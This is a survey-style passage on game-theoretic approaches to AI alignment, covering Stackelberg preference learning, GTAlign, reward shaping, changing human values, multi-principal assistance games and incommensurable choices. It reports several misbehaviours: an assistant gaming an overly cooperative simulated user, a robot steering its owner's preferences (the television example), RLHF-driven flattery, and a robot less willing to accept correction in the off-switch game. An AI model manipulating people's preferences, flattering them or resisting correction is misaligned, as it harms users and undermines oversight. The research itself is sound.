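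Training with simulated users can give an assistant bad habits. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an assistant that learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the overly cooperative simulated user revealed another part of its goal each time. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns more generally that an assistant trained with a role-playing model may fail with real people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also uses simulated users to train an assistant to find out missing details within a limited number of exchanges, but then tests the assistant with people.

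Another group, which includes Dragan, tried to avoid inferring a reward. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase the programmer's empowerment, meaning their ability to bring about the changes they want. The assistant learned to leave important decisions to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

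### When no answer is best

RLHF usually fits a reward model that gives every answer a score, but some patterns of preference don't fit any scores. Suppose people rank three answers to the same prompt like this:

| Share of people | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Whichever answer a model gives, a majority would have preferred another one. No scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the answer RLHF trains the model to give may depend on which pairs people compared. For example, A gets the top score if nobody compared A with C, but B gets it if nobody compared A with B.

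An earlier method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Here it gives A half the time, B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) replace this simultaneous game with one in which two policies move in turn. The leader gives an answer $y$, and the follower sees it and gives another answer $y'$. Leaving out the terms that keep both policies close to the original model, the game is

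$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid y)}\big[P(y\succ y')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the leader's policy, $\omega$ is the follower's, and $P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. People supply these preferences but don't play.

The follower's best reply to A is C, to B is A, and to C is B. Against these replies, A wins 40% of comparisons, B wins 35% and C wins 25%, so the leader chooses A.

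Going first is a disadvantage here, since the Nash policy would win 50% of the time. Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem that leading never hurts applies when the follower sees the leader's strategy, including any probabilities, but not the action drawn from it. Here the follower sees the answer itself, so the leader can't gain by randomising.

### What the follower adds

The follower sees the first answer, A, and can improve on it. The 40% of users who favour A are already satisfied, and everybody else prefers C to A, so the follower offers C second, even though only 25% favour it. Offering B second would give more people their favourite (35%), but the 25% who favour C like B less than A. If the user asks again, the follower replies to C with B, so everybody sees their favourite within three answers.

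Pásztor and colleagues calculate that when the three groups are equally large, a user sees their favourite within two answers 67% of the time, and always within three. With repeated draws from the Nash policy, the figures are only 56% and 70%, because the same answer can come up more than once. A program that listed the three answers in random order would do as well as the follower. Real prompts have too many possible answers to list, so a useful follower must learn which changes people tend to prefer.

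In the experiments, one language model played both roles. As the follower, it received the prompt, its first answer and an instruction to improve on it. The researchers started with a model of half a billion parameters and estimated preferences from human ratings of answers. A preference model then judged the results:

| Answers from | Preferred to the original model's | Preferred to the RLHF model's | Preferred to the Nash-trained model's |
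|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 73% | 61% | 50% |
| Follower | 80% | 66% | 59% |

The follower has the advantage of revising a draft, so the researchers had the other models revise answers too. The RLHF model's revisions were preferred to its own first answers only 40% of the time, and the Nash-trained model's revisions 49% of the time. The Stackelberg follower's revisions were preferred at least 60% of the time, even when another model had written the draft. Telling a model to improve an answer is therefore not enough without training it to revise.

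They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters, using another language model to supply the preferences. Adjusted for answer length, its win rate on a benchmark that approximates human judgements rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. Its accuracy on instructions that a program can check rose from 67% to 72% for the leader but fell to 62% for the follower.

The follower revises the first answer towards what the population prefers, without information about why a particular user disliked it. Pásztor and colleagues list this lack of interaction with the user as a limitation.

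### GTAlign gives the model a payoff of its own

In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the user as a player. The user can ask a vague or a detailed question, and the model can answer directly, ask for clarification, or answer and add a question. In their example, a vague question and a direct answer give each player a payoff of 1, and neither gains by changing only their own move. If the model asks for clarification, its payoff first drops to 0. The user then gives more detail, the model answers and suggests a next step, and both get 3.

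Before it replies, a GTAlign model writes a table of such payoffs in its reasoning and looks for the option that is best for both sides. Its training rewards

$$W=\sqrt{U\,L},$$

where $U$ is the user's welfare and $L$ is the model's. Half of $U$ depends on the quality of the answer and half on keeping the answer and reasoning short. $L$ gives 40% of its weight to quality, 20% to length, and 40% to writing the game-theoretic reasoning correctly.

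These weights are the same for everybody, so the user has no private goal for the model to infer. The model's "welfare" is just a score that its designers chose, yet it can outweigh a benefit to the user, whereas in an assistance game only the user's payoff would count. For example, a reply with $U=0.9$ and $L=0.4$ earns 0.6, the same as one with $U=0.6$ and $L=0.6$.

In the experiments, GTAlign gave users less welfare than training on $U$ alone on three kinds of task (writing, ambiguous questions and safety), but more on mathematics problems. Three people rated its answers at 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.73 for a model fine-tuned to imitate example answers.

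A provider can also edit the payoff table while the model is reasoning. When Zhu and colleagues subtracted the cost of a longer exchange from the payoffs of users who pay by the amount of text, the model switched from asking a question to answering directly. They acknowledge that the same mechanism creates a risk of manipulation.

### Designing a reward for a model that follows

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the provider of the reward model the leader and the language model the follower. The provider already has an estimate $r_U$ of what the user wants, but can give the language model a different reward $r$. The model's response is

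$$\rho_r(y)\propto\rho_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the new one closer to it.

Suppose the original model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta=1$, training on these true values raises the probability of the neutral answer to only 23%, and the user gets an average value of 1.23. If the provider instead sets the rewards to 0 and 3, the probability rises to 69% and the user's average value to 1.69. The provider serves the user better by exaggerating the user's preference because this counteracts the original model's bias.

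Larger rewards would push the model further, but they would also make it more likely to find poor answers that score well. Wang and colleagues therefore limit rewards to a range from 0 to $B$. They prove that the best reward is then $B$ for every answer the user values above some threshold and 0 for every answer below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up getting. In the example it is 1.69, which is between the values of the two answers.

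A smoothed version of this rule achieved the highest average reward in all four test settings. GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as those from the unshaped reward about 67% of the time. That figure includes ties, so it overstates the advantage.

### Which games have a person in them

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and classes leader-follower methods as sequential interaction. Wang and colleagues' method and Stackelberg learning from human feedback both fit there. In one surveyed method, the language model leads and the reward model follows, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' arrangement. GTAlign is harder to place because it combines everyone's payoffs into a single objective, $\sqrt{UL}$, and the survey classes such methods as alternatives to games.

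The methods also differ in whether anybody in the game has a private goal:

| Method | Players | Where the person's wants come from |
|---|---|---|
| AssistanceZero | Person and assistant | A goal that only the person knows |
| REVOIR | User and assistant | An intention that only the user knows |
| GTAlign | User and model | A formula that the designers fixed for all users |
| Stackelberg learning from human feedback | Two policies that write answers | Comparisons that many people or another model made |
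| Stackelberg reward shaping | Reward provider and language model | A reward model that the provider already has |

Cai and colleagues call a policy in a preference game aligned if no other policy beats it on average in people's comparisons. Even a policy guaranteed to meet this standard can give a particular user an answer they dislike, as the Nash policy often does in the three-answer example.

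The survey also covers games in which the people giving feedback are also players. When several people with different goals train one model, each may misreport their preferences to steer the model toward their own goals. Someone working alone with an assistant that shares their reward and interprets them correctly has no reason to misreport.

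## People whose values change, conflict or cannot be ranked

Assistance games assume one person whose reward parameter $\theta$ never changes. But a robot can change what a person wants, and people who share a robot may disagree about what it should do. Sometimes a person can't say which of two options is better, however long they think about it.

### Television or walks

A car that makes drivers yield changes what they do, and a household robot might also change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, modelled this by letting the robot's action $a_t$ affect the reward parameter as well as the state:

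$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, $\theta$ represents everything that affects how a person judges an outcome, including beliefs and emotions.

Suppose a robot decides once a month whether to switch on the television every evening or do nothing, in which case its owner goes for walks. At first the owner rates a month of walks at 5 and a month of television at 3. After one month of television the ratings become 2 and 8, and they stay there. Over a year, the totals are:

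| Ratings used | Walks all year | Television all year |
|---|---|---|
| The first ratings | 60 | 36 |
| The later ratings | 24 | 96 |
| The owner's ratings at the time | 60 | 91 |

A robot that maximises the person's satisfaction, as rated at the time, chooses television, because one month rated 3 leads to eleven months rated 8. A robot that uses the person's initial ratings chooses walks. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

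The numbers alone can't settle which ratings the robot should serve. Many people would say that the first ratings should count here. But if the robot were encouraging piano practice, which the owner finds dull for a month and then loves, most people would side with the later ratings, even though the numbers could be exactly the same.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might give the robot:

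| Objective | Ratings that count | Choice in the example | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's ratings at each moment | Television | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The ratings at the end | Television | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The ratings at the start | Walks | Can hold people to wants they would have outgrown |
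| Natural shifts | The ratings the person would have had without the robot | Walks | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The ratings at each moment, but the robot must not alter how they develop | Walks | May leave the robot almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The current ratings, for the next step only | Walks | Can still change people, and plans badly |
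| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could have | Walks | Often permits only inaction |

The robot's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. With real-time reward, walks score 5 and television 3 over one month, but over two months television scores 11 and walks 10. Carroll and colleagues proved that in problems with two reward functions and a one-way change between them, if average satisfaction after the change can exceed the best available without it, the change is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon. Final reward is worse in this respect. The robot switches on the television even with a horizon of one month, because the owner afterwards rates that month at 8.

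A short horizon doesn't reliably prevent a robot from changing its owner's ratings. If the owner had first rated television at 6, a myopic robot would have chosen it immediately and changed the ratings without planning to. Clickbait works similarly in recommendation systems, since it raises engagement now and erodes trust later. A system with a longer horizon can take that loss of trust into account, which is one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

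Under initial reward, the robot gains nothing from changing the ratings it uses. But if it first asks its owner after a month of television, it will keep the television on, even if the owner later comes to prefer walks again. The robot can also cause people to lose the wants it serves. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him in that life.

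ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. The robot may follow a policy $\pi$ only if every reward function rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta.$$

The robot picks a passing policy that no other passing policy can improve on for one reward function without doing worse for another. Television loses 2 a month by the first ratings, so here the robot does nothing. If it could arrange gardening, which the owner would always rate at 6, it could do so, because both sets of ratings put gardening above walks.

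Some existing training methods resemble these objectives. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks come close to optimizing real-time reward. In RLHF, people usually judge an answer after reading it, which is closer to final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest this helps explain why language models flatter people.

The examples are tiny, and they show that each definition can fail or become too cautious, but not how often this would happen in practice. The researchers also assumed that the robot knows every reward function and how each action changes it, which a real robot would have to learn. This assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. A more serious gap is that people in the model can't state a preference about being changed. The owner may not mind liking television, but may strongly object to a robot making them like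 it.

### Asking again later

Regularly asking people what they want fits the definition of value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, which McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) gave in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* after reviewing 172 papers. Asking would help if the owner's tastes changed for unrelated reasons, but it wouldn't help with the television, because after the first month the owner would sincerely report 2 and 8. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that when a system satisfies expressed preferences, this doesn't show whether it respects people or has shaped what they want.

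*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* separates easier cases of changing preferences from harder ones. If someone changes their mind because they have learned something, the robot can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. But when tastes drift or adapt to an addictive environment, the later wants aren't better informed than the earlier ones, so somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. Cai and colleagues describe how to model changing values as a hidden state, with a payoff for the whole history of the interaction. This makes the problem easier to write down, but the designer still has to choose the payoff.

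### Two people and one light switch

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended assistance games to a robot that serves several people. Each person $i$ has a private reward function $R_i$ and tries to maximise it. The robot maximises some combination of these functions, such as their sum or the payoff of the worst-off person. The game is therefore no longer fully cooperative, and people may have a reason to mislead the robot.

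Suppose a robot sets the lights in a shared office anywhere from 0 (off) to 1 (full). One person wants 0.4 and the other wants 0.9, and each person's loss is the square of the difference between the setting and the level they want. The robot asks both people what level they want and uses the average, which minimizes their total loss if both answer truthfully.

| | First report | Second report | Setting | Total loss |
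|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.125 |
| The first person exaggerates | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.205 |
| Both exaggerate | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The last row is a Nash equilibrium. The second person is worse off than if both had been honest, but returning to an honest report would lower the lights to 0.45. The robot also wrongly infers that one person wants darkness.

Demonstrations are open to the same trick. The inverse reinforcement learning method that Fickinger and colleagues studied looks for rewards that reproduce the average features of everybody's demonstrations. If $\phi(\tau_j)$ is what person $j$ demonstrated and $\phi_i^*$ is what person $i$ wants the robot to do, then person $i$ should aim for

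$$\phi(\tau_i)=N\phi_i^*-\sum_{j\ne i}\phi(\tau_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of people. In the office this is $2\times0.4-0.9=-0.1$, and the nearest possible report is 0. In a test on a small grid, an honest demonstration was best for a person whose partner valued some of the same things, but not for one whose partner valued something else entirely.

### When honesty pays

Economists call a rule that avoids this problem "straightforward", meaning that each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues used a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that such rules are rare. If people care little about the demonstrations themselves, a rule that doesn't use chance is straightforward only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide.

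The theorem applies when people can have any preferences. In the office, each person has one favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it, so the robot can use a better rule and take the middle value of the two reports and a fixed default of 0.5. With honest reports, the lights go to 0.5, and neither person can move them closer to their own wish by exaggerating. The lights end up where they did when both people lied to the averaging robot, but this robot learns their true wishes. Fickinger and colleagues point out that people rarely have such simple preferences in real tasks.

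Their alternative is to learn from choices that matter to the person making them. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, had each person maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i)+\mathbb E\big[R_i(\tau_R)\big],$$

where $\tau_i$ is the person's demonstration, $\tau_R$ is what the robot does afterwards, and $\beta$ is the weight on the demonstration's own consequences. Suppose payoffs are whole numbers and the robot's later behaviour is never worth more than $M$ to anybody. If $\beta$ is greater than $M$, even the smallest sacrifice during the demonstration outweighs anything a person could gain by misleading the robot.

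A smaller weight also helps. If each office worker has to work for a day under the light they demonstrate, and cares about that day as much as about the robot's later setting ($\beta=1$), the workers demonstrate 0.28 and 1 at the new equilibrium. The average is 0.64, close to the result of honest demonstrations. In a vote among three people with three options, the researchers found that the same weight cut the share of preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

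This protection disappears when a demonstration has no consequences for the person giving it. The researchers' example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it extreme messages, which had no consequences for them.

Even if everyone reports honestly, the robot must still decide how to combine the reports. If a third person in the office also wants 0.4, the average falls to 0.57, but a robot that looks after the worst-off person stays at 0.65. The traditional argument for adding up payoffs is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sets out. If everybody has the same beliefs, everybody and the robot maximise expected utility, and the robot prefers whatever they all prefer, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of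 theirs. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and choosing them raises the same problem a car faces when it compares two drivers' losses. The theorem also assumes that each person has a utility function.

### Choices with no ranking

A utility function gives every option a number, so any two options are either equal or ranked. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with an elderly mother. The student found neither option better. They weren't equal either, because a slightly larger contribution to the war would have broken a tie but wouldn't have settled this choice. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

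A robot that assumes a person has a reward function will misread someone who cannot rank their options. Suppose an assistant repeatedly asks someone to choose between a job near their family and a job abroad, and they pick each half the time. When the job near their family pays 100 euros a year more, they still pick it half the time. But when the choice is between that job with and without the extra money, they always take the money. In the noisily rational model, the first two results mean that the extra 100 euros is worth nothing and the third means that it is worth something, so no reward function fits all three.

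In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes a broader argument against assistance games, starting from David Hume's observation that facts alone never establish what ought to be done. A choice may reflect a moral commitment, a whim, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the robot, and more records of choices won't show which of these the robot should respect. An assistance game avoids deriving values from facts by assuming that the person has a utility function and using behaviour to estimate it. Spizzirri replies that this assumption is itself a claim about values, disguised as a modelling choice.

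The second step is that the assumption is false. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If that is right, the person has no true utility function for the robot to estimate. Making the robot uncertain about which utility function the person has doesn't help, because it still assumes that there is one.

Hume's point that a conclusion about values requires a premise about values proves little on its own. A designer can supply that premise by openly deciding that a robot should serve a person's wishes, then use behaviour as evidence of what those wishes are. This can still be a bad premise, so the argument depends on whether people's wishes have the form that the model gives them.

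People who hold several values may still be able to rank their options. Wang stresses that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between the values behind them. Someone may value both safety and speed, with no general rule for trading one against the other, and still easily choose between two routes to work. The student's dilemma shows that a utility function can't represent every choice a person faces, but it doesn't show that a utility function fails for a person making soup.

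*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. It rejects them for a general-purpose assistant because people construct preferences from reasons and values, and those reasons sometimes don't settle which option to prefer.

Some decision theorists argue that rational people must rank all their options, because anyone who doesn't can be exploited. Someone who cannot rank a job near their family against a job abroad might swap the first for the second, then swap back to the first at 100 euros less pay. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies that people can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down.

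### What defenders can say

Wang proposes that a robot represent a hard choice with several reward functions, each weighting the person's objectives slightly differently. The robot prefers an option only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose Lisbon scores 6 for cost and 3 for architecture, Barcelona scores 3 and 6, and any weight on cost from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable. At 0.4 Barcelona wins by 4.8 to 4.2, and at 0.6 Lisbon wins by the same margin, so the robot reports a hard choice. Raising Lisbon's cost score to 6.5 doesn't change this, as the student's case requires. Raising it to 8 makes Lisbon better at every reasonable weight.

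Spizzirri objects that such methods only postpone the problem, because the robot must eventually act. The objection is a good one for a self-driving car, which can't hand every difficult trade-off to a passenger, as Wang also acknowledges. It is much weaker for an assistant that books holidays, which can explain the trade-off and let the person choose. Like ParetoUD, the unanimity rule avoids taking sides and will often leave the robot with no recommendation.

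Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reply within the assistance-game framework. They prove that if a robot forces a person to choose between options the person can't compare, the person will look irrational to it, because they may choose differently next time. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to wait for a decision from someone it considers erratic. Ignoring that some options can't be compared can therefore make a robot less likely to accept correction, even when the person has made no mistake. They conclude that the robot must allow for incomplete preferences by letting people say they can't compare two options.

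That would give the robot better data, though Wang doubts that most people can reliably tell an incomparable pair from one they feel indifferent or unsure about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would instead train an assistant to meet agreed standards for its role. A good assistant would help somebody make an informed decision about which job to take, without pretending to know which one they should choose. Wang answers that standards can conflict too, so an assistant that should be both honest and kind may face a hard choice of its own.

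The most direct reply to Spizzirri is that uncertainty over rewards is a modelling tool, not a theory of value. An engineer can give a kitchen robot beliefs about which recipe its user wants without thinking that the user's values are a number. The model only has to make the robot ask, wait and help at the right moments, and engineers can test whether it does. Benavoli and colleagues take this approach. They adopt the goal of maximising human utility but say explicitly that they don't necessarily endorse it.

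This works for the kitchen, and Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor. It works less well as the robot acts more independently. If an assistant arranges somebody's career around its best estimate of their utility function, the practical result is the same even if its designers regarded the function as a convenient fiction.
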